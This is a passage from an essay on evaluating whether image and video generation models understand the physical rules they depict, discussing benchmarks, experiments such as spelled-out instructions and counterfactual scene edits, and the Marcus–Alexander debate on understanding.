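The picture alone is often not enough to identify the type of failure. A lake on the wrong side of the dam could come from misreading the river or from a slip in the drawing. Written reasoning helps, but it may not describe the process that produced the picture. Liu and colleagues define the knowledge type as a failure to trigger the relevant knowledge, so it covers both a model that never learned the rule and one that learned it but didn't use it.

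Different models can fail the same task at different stages. One GRADE item asked models to fill in a missing entry in a figure about history. The strong commercial models put their text in the wrong empty space. Two weaker open models, Qwen-Edit-2511 and Step-1X, chose the right space but filled it with the wrong year and event.

### Spelling out the rule

The main way to separate these causes is to keep the input and the target picture fixed and rewrite the instruction so that it says what to draw. An original GeoR-Bench prompt might ask how a delta will develop, and the rewritten one might ask for new branching channels on its seaward side. Both GRADE and GeoR-Bench include this experiment, with these results for strict accuracy:

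| Test | Model | Original instruction | Spelled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRADE, 68 items | Nano Banana 2 | 35.3% | 65.7% |
| GRADE, 68 items | Qwen-Edit-2511 | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GeoR-Bench | Nano Banana Pro | 35.0% | 46.3% |
| GeoR-Bench | GPT-Image-2 | 42.7% | 45.3% |
| GeoR-Bench | Qwen-Edit-2511 | 10.3% | 24.7% |
| GeoR-Bench | FLUX.2 dev | 5.1% | 14.6% |

When the instruction supplied the science, Nano Banana 2 got about 20 more of the 68 GRADE items right, so it was already able to draw those answers. About a third of the items still failed. Missing knowledge can't easily explain those failures. The model must have misread something or drawn it badly, unless the judge was wrong.

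A large gain doesn't show that the model already had the rule. Zheng and colleagues conclude from Nano Banana Pro's improvement that it has "latent geoscience capability" that explicit instructions activate. That may be true, but a model that had learned nothing about deltas could also add channels where a user told it to, just as it could add a window to a house.

Some of the gain probably comes from the instructions being easier to follow. Nano Banana 2's consistency score on GRADE rose from 83.8 to 93.0 out of 100, although that score depends little on scientific knowledge. An instruction that names the exact change makes it clearer what should stay the same.

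Small gains are also ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-Image-2 gained only 2.6 points because it was already using what it knew. But more than half of its images still failed under the explicit instructions, so it may have been unable to draw what they described. Some images may also have failed on visual quality, which clearer instructions might not improve. And if the test used 222 images, as the published percentages imply, 2.6 points is about six images, a difference that could come from rerunning the model with new random seeds.

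The GeoR-Bench comparison may also overstate the gains from rewriting prompts. Zheng and colleagues rewrote only a "matched subset" of the prompts and don't give its size, yet the scores they list for the original prompts are the same as those for the full benchmark. If the scores for the rewritten prompts cover only the subset, part of each gain could be due to the subset being easier.

### Hints that give away less

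A landscape test could use hints that reveal the answer by degrees. For the river and the ridge, a tester might add one of these sentences to the ordinary instruction:

1. "Make sure the geology is correct."
2. "Remember that rivers run downhill."
3. "The river passes through a gap in the ridge, cut down to the valley floor."

The first hint contains no geology, so if it raises the share of valid rivers from 60 to 85 percent, the model must already have learned something about how rivers run but not always used it. If only the second hint helps, the model may not have learned the rule, or it may have needed a more specific reminder. If only the third helps, the model may be unable to work out what the rule means for this scene, whether or not it has learned the rule.

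Two controls would make the results easier to interpret. The tester could give a hint of the same length about the light or the trees, to see whether extra detail of any kind improves the picture. The tester could also ask for a river that climbs over the ridge. If the model draws that as reliably as it draws the gap, its success with the third hint is evidence that it follows instructions, but little evidence that it knows geology.

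### One rule in four forms

The other main method tests the same rule in several ways. For the rule that scree comes from the cliff above it, a tester could:

- ask the model in words where the rubble at the foot of a cliff comes from
- show it two pictures that differ only in whether the rubble matches the cliff, and ask which is possible
- ask for an ordinary mountain landscape
- show it that landscape in a new conversation and ask whether anything in it is geologically impossible

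A model that draws white rubble under a black cliff and then finds the mistake has some form of the rule. The set should again include valid pictures, to measure false alarms. The scores also need a correction for guessing. Choosing at random between two pictures gives 50 percent on average, so 75 percent is halfway between chance and a perfect score.

If the model misses the mistake, it may lack the rule or may have misread the colour of the rubble. *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?* (Zhu, Kan and colleagues, 2026) found that reading pictures was often the main bottleneck for models that both read and draw, and that even accurate visual aids often failed to help them. So the tester should first ask the model what colour the rubble and the cliff are.

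### The Generative AI Paradox

An early study of this kind reversed the usual expectation that making something is harder than understanding it. West and colleagues (2023), in *The Generative AI Paradox*, proposed that models can produce expert-looking work without the understanding that a person would need to produce it. They wrote the hypothesis as

g(human) = g(model) ⟹ u(human) − u(model) > ε

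where g is performance at generating, u is performance at understanding, and ε is a reasonably large margin. In words, a person who generated as well as the model would understand considerably better.

They measured understanding in two ways. In the selective test, a model had to pick the right answer to a task from several candidates. In the interrogative test, it had to answer questions about something a model had generated. For text, they compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with people on 13 sets of tasks. On ten of the sets, at least one model did better than people at generating answers but worse at selecting them.

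The difference between models and people grew when the wrong answers resembled the right one. When GPT-4 had to choose the best summary of an article, its accuracy fell from 100 percent with obviously wrong alternatives to 19 percent with subtly wrong ones, while people stayed accurate. On a similar test with images, the accuracy of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, fell from 100 to about 69 percent.

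The image results are weaker evidence about whether one model understands its own pictures, because Midjourney drew the pictures and separate systems, such as OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, chose between them or answered questions about them. West and colleagues also didn't ask people to draw. They assumed that the average person could not match Midjourney's style, which is surely right, but a person with no talent for drawing can still put a river in the right place. All of these systems are now old, so the study's lasting contribution is its method.

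### Correct definitions, wrong examples

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite case, in which a model explains a concept correctly and then misapplies it. For example, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then recognised that they didn't.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few good questions can rule out every misunderstanding. They call such a set of questions a keystone. An interpretation f labels every possible example of a concept as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. If a person's f agrees with f* on the keystone, it agrees everywhere. A model has "potemkin understanding" if its f agrees with f* on the keystone but differs elsewhere. The name comes from Potemkin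 villages, façades with nothing behind them.

They tested seven language models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, using the definition as the keystone. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed 40 percent of the tasks that required a new example and 40 percent of those that required editing one. They also classified about 28 percent of examples wrongly, which is published as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

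The models also contradicted themselves. Mancoridis and colleagues had each model generate an example of a concept, or a deliberate non-example, and later asked it whether its output fitted the concept. On a scale from 0 for perfect agreement to 1 for guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and the reasoning model o3-mini scored 0.03. But step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably prevent contradictions. In a test where models wrote related questions, answered them and graded their own answers, o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, scoring 0.66 against 0.46.

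A LessWrong post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students often memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study never measured how often people fail the same tasks. It also questions the use of Reddit posts as psychology examples and argues that doubling the error rates makes them look worse. Doubling is a standard way to allow for guessing, though readers can mistake the result for the percentage of wrong answers. The post halves all three failure rates to reverse the doubling, but the paper doubled only the classification rate, so the two 40 percent figures should not be halved.

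Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of the first objection. When they also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with a concept, its later performance improved only modestly. Their answer on human performance is weaker because it relies on examples of mistakes that they believe no one who understood the concept would make. Experts do misapply concepts they could define, as in the seismic experiment, where most of the geoscientists missed the inversion though many of them could presumably have explained the term. The study is good evidence that a correct definition was a poor guide to what those models could do, but it doesn't show that people don't have the same fault.

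### Models that both read and draw

Newer tests have one system answer the same question in words and in a picture. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models*, wrote 646 such questions. For example, a model might have to name the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude* and also draw him. On general knowledge, GPT-Image-1 answered 95.9 percent of the questions correctly in text, 68.0 percent in pictures and 66.7 percent in both. These percentages are consistent with a set of 147 questions, of which the model got 98 right in both forms, 43 only in text, 2 only in pictures and 4 in neither.

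Succeeding in words but failing in pictures was therefore about twenty times as common as the reverse. This is compatible with West and colleagues, who compared models with people and assumed that people draw worse. It also doesn't show that GPT-Image-1 failed to use its knowledge in all 43 cases, because drawing a recognisable face is harder than writing a name. In addition, the paper's illustrations show GPT-5-mini giving the text answers and GPT-Image-1 drawing the pictures, so the knowledge and the drawing may belong to different models.

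A model that reads and draws with one network may not use the same knowledge for both. Wang and colleagues trained three open models of this kind on about 100 facts, some deliberately false, such as that a microwave oven is a rice cooker. Training a model to give the new answers in text greatly improved its text answers but barely changed its pictures, and training it to draw them had the opposite effect. The experiment is small, but it suggests that a model may be able to use a rule when answering questions and not when drawing.

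Written reasoning can sometimes help a model use what it understands when it draws. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) found that having a model reason step by step before drawing narrowed the gap between understanding and drawing in controlled tests and helped it retrieve newly learned facts. However, *What Generation Knows* (October 2026) describes persistent gaps and limited transfer from drawing to understanding.

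Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking in Pictures*, ran the experiment that best separates the causes. Their test, RIG-Bench, consists of visual problems whose answers are pictures, such as completing a pattern or predicting the next scene. On 200 of these problems, they compared pictures the system drew directly with pictures it drew from its own written answer and pictures it drew from the correct answer. The scores are out of 100.

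| System | Direct | From its own answer | From the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 33.6 | 39.7 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3.5 with Qwen-Image-Edit | 37.3 | 36.4 | 39.0 |
| Qwen3.5 with Emu3.5 | 32.8 | 46.2 | 52.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image Preview | 59.1 | 66.5 | 64.0 |

The middle column matters most because nobody outside the system supplied the answer. Gemini's gain of 7.4 points suggests that it sometimes worked out the answer but didn't use it when drawing directly. In the two Qwen3.5 systems, Emu3.5 and Qwen-Image-Edit received identical written answers from the same language model. Emu3.5 drew much better with them, but Qwen-Image-Edit did not, even when the answer was correct, so Qwen-Image-Edit's main problem was turning an answer into a picture.

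Each system had some problems, between 4.5 and 9.9 percent of the total, that it answered correctly in words and drew correctly when given the answer, but failed when drawing directly. These are the clearest cases of unused knowledge, but luck may explain some of them. If a model draws a scene correctly 70 percent of the time whether or not it is given the answer, it will fail when drawing directly and succeed when given the answer 21 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.7). Generating several pictures for each problem and instruction would show how much of the gap between the instructions is not due to luck.

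### A worked table for landscapes

Suppose a tester checks one model on 40 geological rules. For each rule, the model answers a question in words and draws ten landscapes to which the rule applies. The tester counts the model as applying a rule in its drawings if at least nine of the ten landscapes obey it.

| | Draws it | Does not draw it |
|---|---|---|
| **States the rule** | 22 rules: the model may be using what it can state | 12 rules: unused knowledge or poor drawing |
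| **Does not state the rule** | 4 rules: a pattern learned from pictures, or a badly worded question | 2 rules: probably missing knowledge |

The 22 rules in the first cell don't prove that the model used the knowledge it stated when drawing. It could have learned the words from textbooks and the appearance from photographs. The model drew 22 of the 34 rules it could state (65 percent) and 4 of the 6 it could not (67 percent). Being able to state a rule therefore didn't appear to help, but six rules are too few to be sure.

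For each of the 12 rules that the model stated but did not draw, the tester can add the model's own wording of the rule to the instruction and ask for ten new landscapes. The tester also needs ten more from the original instruction as a control, because rules chosen for their bad results will often do better the second time by chance. If 2 of the 12 now pass with the original instruction and 7 pass with the model's own wording, the model probably had about five rules that it wasn't using. The five that still fail need a more exact instruction, such as where the river should cross the ridge. If that doesn't work either, the model probably can't draw what the rule requires.

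The model followed four rules in its images that it couldn't state in words, such as the rule that side valleys end high on the wall of a glacial trough. It may have learned these rules only from pictures. *Can Visual Generation Expand What Unified Multimodal Models Know?* (2026) cites experiments on this effect, called modal aphasia, in which models learned to reproduce images accurately but could not reliably describe them. The tester should still ask the question again without technical terms, because the model may be able to describe such a valley but fail when the question uses the phrase "hanging valley".

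The remaining two rules are the best candidates for missing knowledge. If one of them is the formula for the apparent slope of tilted layers, the tester can give the model the formula and the angles for the scene. If the model then draws the layers correctly, it could already draw them and probably lacked only the rule. If it still draws them at the wrong angle, it may lack both the rule and the ability to draw it.

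## Testing the same scene under changed conditions

A model that can both state a rule and draw it correctly may still follow it only in scenes like those in its training pictures. A tester can check this by changing one condition of a scene and seeing what else changes with it. Few if any photographs show a fresh landslide damming the Merced River in the middle of Yosemite Valley, so a model asked for that scene can't simply recall it, although it could still borrow from photographs of landslide lakes elsewhere.

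Changing a condition also gives the tester more to check, because some parts of the scene must change and others must stay the same. Both kinds of check are needed, since a model could pass every check on what must stay by returning the original picture, and most of the checks on what must change by drawing a new, valid valley.

### One valley, four changes

One example starts with a picture of a river that leaves a mountain lake, runs past a cliff and enters a shallow bay beside a steep headland. The cliff is pale sandstone in sloping layers, with pale scree at its foot. The tester gives this picture to an editing model four times, each time with one instruction.

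| Instruction | What must change | What must stay |
|---|---|---|
| Move the camera to the side | Outlines, overlaps, the slope of the layers as they appear in the picture | The order of the layers, the river's course, the direction of shadows on the ground |
| Lower the sea by 20 metres | The shoreline, the length of the river, the strip of exposed sea floor | The lake, the cliff, the mountains |
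| Show the valley just after a flood | Gravel bars, plants near the river, driftwood, perhaps the channel | Solid rock, trees above the flood line, the height of the sea |
| Make the cliff black lava instead of sandstone | The cliff's colour and texture, the scree below it | Light, season, sea level, the direction in which water flows |

Moving the camera is the easiest change to check exactly. If layers slope at an angle α on a flat, vertical cliff face, and a distant, level camera views that face from an angle θ away from head-on, the slope in the picture, α′, follows from

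tan α′ = tan α / cos θ

Layers that slope at 16 degrees on the face appear to slope at 30 degrees from a camera 60 degrees to the side. The model can invent anything that wasn't visible in the first picture, such as the back of the headland, so the tester should score only what was.

How far the shoreline moves depends on the slope of the sea floor. In the bay, where the floor falls 2 metres in every 100, a 20-metre drop in sea level moves the shoreline out by a kilometre. Off the headland, where it falls 50 metres in every 100, the shoreline moves only 40 metres. A photograph doesn't show these slopes, so the tester must either give them in the instruction or check only that the shoreline moves farther in the bay than off the headland. The river has to continue across the exposed ground to the new shore. The mountain lake stays at the same level because its outlet sets that level, and a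 model that lowered the lake along with the sea would be treating all the water in the picture as one object.

The instruction also has to specify how long ago sea level fell. A river can extend to a new shore quickly, but over thousands of years it may also cut into the exposed sea floor and then into its old valley.

A flood has many possible results, so the tester should check whether the picture stays within physical limits instead of comparing it with one correct answer. If the water rose three metres, driftwood should lie no higher than the peak water level, which falls gently down the valley and is about the same on both banks, or a little higher on the outside of a bend. An ordinary flood can move a gravel bar overnight but can't tilt the sandstone, so the rock layers should lie at the same angle as before.

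Unlike the other three changes, a change of rock never happens to a real valley. A valley in lava would probably have had a different shape from the start, so fewer features of the scene must stay the same. But this change includes the neatest single check of the four. If the cliff turns black and the scree below it stays pale, the model has followed the instruction but broken the rule that scree matches the cliff it fell from.

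### Directions through Manhattan

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest demonstration of what such tests can reveal, though it studies taxi routes rather than pictures. The researchers took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, worked out routes on a map of 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They then trained neural networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes on maps with slightly altered distances, and one from random wanderings.

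All three models did very well by the usual standards. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and 96 to 99 percent of the routes they produced between new pairs of places were valid. A linear probe, the tool researchers used to find depth inside image generators, could identify the current intersection from the models' activations more than 90 percent of the time.

Vafa and colleagues use a game to explain why legal turns are weak evidence. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

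They therefore used two stricter measures. One, sequence compression, compares two routes that arrive at the same intersection with the same destination. The streets ahead are identical, so the model should accept exactly the same continuations after both routes. The pair scores 1 if the model does so and 0 if it doesn't.

Sequence distinction compares routes that lead to different situations, where some continuations are possible after one route but not the other. Recall is the share of these differences that the model's predictions reproduce, and precision is the share of the differences in its predictions that are real. Only the shortest sequences that separate the two situations count, so a model gets no credit for the many continuations that both allow.

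| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes | Valid routes with half the turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 35% | 20% | 99% | 0% |
| Shortest, distances altered | 5% | 37% | 24% | 96% | 0% |
| Random | 50% | 99% | 100% | 99% | 97% |

The last column shows the results when the researchers forced detours by replacing some of a model's turns with other legal turns chosen at random. For the model trained on shortest paths, replacing 1 percent of turns cut the share of valid routes from 99 to 69 percent.

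Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map that each model's routes implied. Their program used the real intersections and added a false street only when no real one could explain a route. The maps contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. Scattered errors don't explain this, because when the researchers put errors into correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real map of Manhattan.

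The evidence is mixed on whether the impossible map caused the failures on detours. The map that the paper prints comes from the model trained on random routes, which handled detours almost perfectly. That model's compression score of 50 percent may also make it look worse than it is. The researchers counted a turn as accepted if the model gave it a probability above 1 percent, so a turn at 1.1 percent after one route and 0.9 percent after another counts as a contradiction. The other two models scored poorly on both measures and also handled detours badly.

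Both measures can be adapted to landscapes, although a valley has no finite list of possible states and the scores would not carry over directly. To test compression, the tester can ask for the same two edits in both orders. Lowering the sea and then moving the camera should give the same scene as making those edits in the opposite order.

To test distinction, the tester needs two valleys that look alike until something happens to them. Suppose each valley has a low saddle leading out of it, 10 metres above the river in the first and 40 metres above it in the second. A landslide then blocks each river with a dam 30 metres high. In the first valley, the lake spills over the saddle before it reaches the top of the dam, and in the second it fills to the top of the dam. A model that draws the same lake in both has not used the height of the saddle.

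### Videos of real experiments

In a video, the condition that changes is time. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduces Physics-IQ, a test based on films of real experiments. The researchers filmed 66 set-ups from three angles, running each one twice. A model is given either the first three seconds or a single frame and has to generate the next five seconds. In one set-up, a rubber duck stands in the middle of a row of dominoes, so the dominoes beyond it should stay up. A model that followed the usual pattern of domino videos would show them all falling.

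Four measures compare the generated video with the real one: where things move, where and when they move, how much they move, and how far the pixels differ. The first divides the area that moves in both videos by the area that moves in either. Two real films of the same experiment score only 0.68 on this measure, because no experiment repeats exactly. Motamed and colleagues set the overall score so that a second real film gets 100.

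VideoPoet scored highest of the eight models, with 29.5, and OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, with 10.0. But Sora's videos looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the generated video out of a pair, it was right 55.6 percent of the time for Sora, close to chance, and 86.9 percent of the time for one version of Google's Lumiere.

Motamed and colleagues conclude that visual realism and physical understanding are unrelated. Eight models are too few to show that, and a moderate relationship in either direction would fit their data. Sora also lost points for cutting to new camera angles, which is more a failure to follow instructions than a failure of physics. One Runway Gen 3 video shows better than the correlation does that every frame can look good while the sequence is impossible. When a burning match went into a glass of water, the model produced a candle, which the match then lit.

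These models are old now, and the test has had problems too. Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, audited it and corrected 57.6 percent of the samples. Some prompts were wrong or left out information needed to predict the result, such as the speed of a ball. Some films included movement unrelated to the experiment. Rädsch and colleagues rewrote the prompts so that a reader who also saw the first frame could work out the outcome without being told it.

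Six models scored between 25.3 and 34.8 on the corrected test, with xAI's Grok Imagine Video first. The best published score on the original version was 62.6 by then, but the two versions use different scales. The order of the six models also changed considerably, so small differences on the original test probably meant little.

In the audit, the commercial model Sora 2 scored 42.8 with the original prompts in October 2025 and 12.7 in April 2026. The October score comes from a single run, but the April runs varied by less than a point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Better prompts raised the April score to 25.3, largely by reducing unwanted camera movement. A tester should therefore record the date as well as the model's name, and run the original and changed scenes on the same day.

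### The nearest example or the law

A model that fails when conditions change may be copying the most similar case it has seen. The best-known evidence comes from *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, for which Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video models from scratch on simulated balls and blocks. They knew exactly what the training videos contained, which outsiders don't know for a commercial model.

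For a ball moving at constant speed, the largest model's average speed error was 0.012 within the range of speeds and sizes it had trained on, close to the measuring program's own error of 0.010. Outside that range the error was 0.427, and training on 100 times as many videos didn't reliably reduce it.

The models matched new scenes to training examples by colour first, then by size, speed and shape, and their mistakes followed this pattern. A model trained only on fast balls, moving in both directions, sometimes turned a slow ball around when it was moving right, apparently because the closest training example was a fast ball moving left. Another model, trained only on red balls and blue squares, turned a red square into a ball. Kang and colleagues found no exception in 1,400 tests of this kind.

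The models could do more than copy the nearest case. When the researchers trained a model on 6 combinations of objects, people judged 67 percent of its videos of new combinations physically wrong. With 60 combinations, the figure was 10 percent. So varied examples helped with new mixtures of familiar things, much as random routes helped in Manhattan. A landscape generator might correctly draw black lava above a bay even if none of its training photographs showed the two together, but still fail to draw a sea level lower than any in those photographs.

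### Video models in 2026

The closest current equivalent of the four changes to the valley is *Motion Without State* (2026), in which Li, Wu and colleagues gave nine video models a first frame showing a ball at the top of a track. They kept the ball's starting point and the laws of physics the same and changed one other thing at a time, such as the shape of the track, the wording of the prompt or the length of the clip.

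In one experiment the track had a barrier in it. A ball's speed v at height h follows from its starting speed v_0 and starting height h_0:

v² = v_0² + 2g(h_0 − h)

A ball released from rest 50 centimetres up can't get over a 60-centimetre barrier, because the square of its speed at the top would have to be negative. The prompt described the ball only as moving along the track under gravity. The generated balls cleared 43 of the 49 barriers higher than their starting point.

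The models drew the track accurately, and the ball sped up and slowed down with its dips and rises. But a long downhill slope produced at most about a third of the acceleration it should have. Li and colleagues found that the ball's speed depended mostly on the slope it had covered in the last fraction of a second. This resembles the mosaic of patches that small image models produce, because each moment is consistent with its neighbours but there is no running total of the height lost.

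In another experiment, the ball bounced off paddles above a tray. One prompt specified that the ball came to rest in the tray, and the other didn't specify the outcome. The wording should make no difference, and in a physical simulation the ball ended up in the tray 91 percent of the time.

| Model | Impossible barriers cleared | In the tray, if the prompt said so | In the tray, if it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
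| Seedance 2.0 | 6 of 6 | 100% | 33% |
| Seedance 2.0 mini | 6 of 6 | 100% | 33% |
| Wan 3.0 | 4 of 4 | 100% | 67% |
| LTX-2.5, distilled | 6 of 6 | 100% | 56% |
| MiniMax-H3 | 6 of 6 | 98% | 2% |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 4 of 5 | 100% | 7% |
| Wan 2.2 | 2 of 6 | 47% | 3% |

The survey *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) had raised the question of whether a generated apple falls because of the physics of the scene or because the prompt said it would. In these scenes, the prompt accounted for much of the result. A landscape test has the same weakness if the instruction states the expected change, as in "lower the sea so that the river extends across the old sea floor".

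Models also stretched the action to fill the clip, so the same fall took almost three times as long in an 8-second clip as in a 3-second one. Gravity calculated from a fall of a given height is inversely proportional to the square of the fall time, so it appeared 5.6 to 7.3 times stronger in the shorter clip. If fall time had scaled exactly with clip length, the ratio would have been (8/3)², or about 7.1.

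None of the nine models is from Google or OpenAI, and results for rolling balls may not carry over to rivers. But other tests from 2026 had broadly similar results. *Apple-π* (2026) found that models did worse when a scene moved from one physical law to another, for example when the speed from a fall had to carry into a collision. *Principia* (2026) compares two objects in the same clip, which avoids the problem of stretched time, and still found blocks of different mass travelling the same distance. Some clips were right, including one in which a solid cylinder rolled down ahead of a hollow one.

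Visual similarity to real footage also doesn't reliably indicate accurate physics. *RigidBench* (2026) tested eight models, including Google's Veo 3.1. Two Seedance models had the smallest errors in the paths of objects but the lowest structural similarity to the real frames.

Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* that video models may become general-purpose tools for vision, as language models did for text. They gave Google's Veo 3 a wide range of visual tasks that it had not been specially trained for, and compared it with Veo 2, released only months earlier, to show how fast such models were improving. However, a language model rewrites the prompt before Veo draws anything, and they acknowledge that the language model probably solved some of the tasks.

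*VGI-Bench* (2026) gives a less favourable picture of visual reasoning. Its examples include a cup that stays put on the lid of a tilting laptop, and objects that vanish or return to an earlier state while the motion looks smooth. The two papers are more compatible than they seem. For Wiedemer and colleagues, a success counts for more than a failure because they set out to show that a capable model can do these things, which is a separate question from whether it does them every time.

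### The best picture and the usual one

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much models' scores depend on whether they must succeed consistently or only once. The test has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, grouped into families of four close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right across repeated tries and all the variants in a family, and scored 100 percent when one success in four tries was enough.

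So on these questions the best models almost always had the ability but sometimes failed to use it. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already answered wrong, which makes failures more common than in everyday use. They also left out image generation, so the result applies to image generators only by analogy. But 73 percent of the wrong answers involved visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

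The same gap can occur between pictures. If a model draws a valid river 70 percent of the time, four attempts have a 99 percent chance (1 − 0.3⁴) of producing at least one valid river, but only a 24 percent chance of all being valid. A company that shows the best of four pictures and a critic who shows the worst are both reporting real results from the same model. Requiring every picture to be valid is as severe as strict accuracy, but it combines pictures instead of criteria.

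These figures assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. If the model always succeeded in 70 percent of valleys and always failed in the rest, both chances would be 70 percent. A wide gap between the two chances means that the model can usually draw the scene but often doesn't, while a narrow gap means that it fails every time in particular valleys. To find out which is happening, a tester has to repeat each change in each valley. *CaliBench* (2026), a test of whether video models get random outcomes right, generates every scene 32 times per model. Even four or five repeats would show whether a failure to lower the sea was a one-off mistake.

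Someone who wants only one good picture might reasonably skip these tests and pick the best of four if the faults are ones they can see, such as a smeared tree. This doesn't work for a river on a ridge if they never check the river. A lay viewer who picks the most beautiful of the four landscapes has only about a 70 percent chance of getting a valid one, even though at least one of the four is almost certainly valid.

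## What passing or failing shows about understanding

Two people can agree that a model draws a valid river in 70 percent of its attempts and still disagree about whether it understands rivers. One may think the failures show that it only imitates photographs, while the other may think it understands rivers fairly well, like a student who gets 70 percent on an exam. Someone else might ask instead whether the pictures are good enough for a particular job.

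### The brake and the gear

Gary Marcus thinks the errors experts find show that image generators imitate rather than understand. In *Form, function, and the giant gulf between drawing a picture and understanding the world*, Marcus (2022) wanted a task with a right answer. A picture of a full coffee cup riddled with holes proved little, because it could pass for surrealism. So he asked for drawings of ordinary objects with certain parts labeled according to their function, as in "Sketch a bicycle and label the parts that roll on the ground". To do this correctly, a system has to connect what a wheel looks like with what it does. Stable Diffusion and a smaller generator called Craiyon mostly failed.

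In April 2026 a user of X sent Marcus a labelled drawing of a bicycle made with ChatGPT Images 2.0, apparently believing it was correct. Marcus (2026), in *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, found several faults in it. The label "seat stay", the name of a tube in the frame, pointed to the rear brake, and the label "rear brake" pointed to the large gear on the back wheel. Many modern bicycles have a disc brake there, but this one had an older kind of brake. The model seems to have combined the labels of one design with the drawing of another.

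Marcus then asked for a tall tandem with a rack and panniers, which few pictures on the internet show. The result had a gear changer inside the back wheel and a "rear brake" that was part of the luggage rack. He concludes that the system doesn't understand what the parts do. These mistakes are serious, like drawing a river that crosses a ridge, because the tandem would not work.

Two pictures are still weak evidence. According to Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026), Images 2.0 had a standard mode and a "thinking" mode with built-in reasoning, and Marcus doesn't say which mode produced the tandem. OpenAI has also since replaced the model with Images 2.5, released in September and described in Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026).

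Many earlier failures of this kind didn't last. In November 2024, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave ChatGPT 17 prompts about the parts of things, such as a rabbit with four ears. It failed 13 of them in all three attempts. Eight months later, Davis reran the prompts for *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025). He counted 11 earlier failures, not 13, and found that only four of those 11 remained.

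### A difference of degree

In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), Scott Alexander argues that there is no fundamental difference between matching patterns and understanding. In his view, systems move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and people call it real understanding once the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. He admits this isn't quite right, because people are still much better at a certain kind of mental agency, but he considers that a large difference of degree.

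Alexander's evidence is a bet he made in 2022 about five prompts, one of which asked for a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat. The best generator of June 2022 got none of the five right. Outside judges credited later generators with one correct prompt that September and two in January 2024. In June 2025 they gave a later generator a clear win, and Alexander counted all five prompts as correct.

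The terms of Alexander's bet were generous. He needed one correct picture out of ten on three of the five prompts, so a model that drew each scene correctly only one time in five would have given him a 99 percent chance of winning. The 2025 pictures were better evidence than the bet required, because GPT-4o got all five scenes right on the first try.

Marcus (2025), in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepts that Alexander won his bet but not that the win shows a general ability. The prompts had been public for three years, so they may have been in the training data, or developers may have trained on similar scenes. GPT-4o failed four times in a row on a new prompt that included a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. Marcus predicts that such failures will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

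He also objects that a single output rarely reveals much about the mechanism behind it, because several mechanisms could have produced it. That is a good point, but it applies to failures as well, including the tandem.

Alexander and Marcus partly disagree about what to count. Alexander's bet was about what a generator can do at its best, while Marcus complains that users can't rely on it to interpret any given prompt correctly. A model could have learned fairly deep patterns and still be unreliable.

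Depth probes give the gradual view some support, since they have found scene structure inside the networks that at least one generator uses when it draws. The view's weakness is that almost any improvement can count as more understanding. Its supporters can make it testable by predicting which scenes the next models will get right, as Alexander did.

### Fitness for a stated use

Some users of image generators don't have to decide what understanding is. A publisher of geology textbooks may only need to know how many of 100 generated cross-sections a geologist would have to redraw, and a game studio whether players will notice a mistake in the river.

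Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, come close to this view. They argue that evaluating generative AI is a measurement problem like those in social science, where researchers have long had to measure contested ideas such as democracy. A test valid for one purpose may not be valid for another, so evaluators have to recheck it in each new context. But Wallach and colleagues would keep abstract concepts and have evaluators define them explicitly before measuring anything.

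It seems wiser to keep the word "understands" than to drop it. Someone who says that a model understands rivers is predicting that it will also draw them correctly in scenes nobody has tried yet. A count of the usable figures in one textbook doesn't give a publisher that prediction, which it will need as soon as it commissions a different book.

### People who draw impossible bicycles

Marcus infers a lack of understanding from a faulty drawing. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, explains why that inference needs care. Babies stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported, so they know something about gravity, but their poor control of their hands hides this knowledge when they drop their toys.

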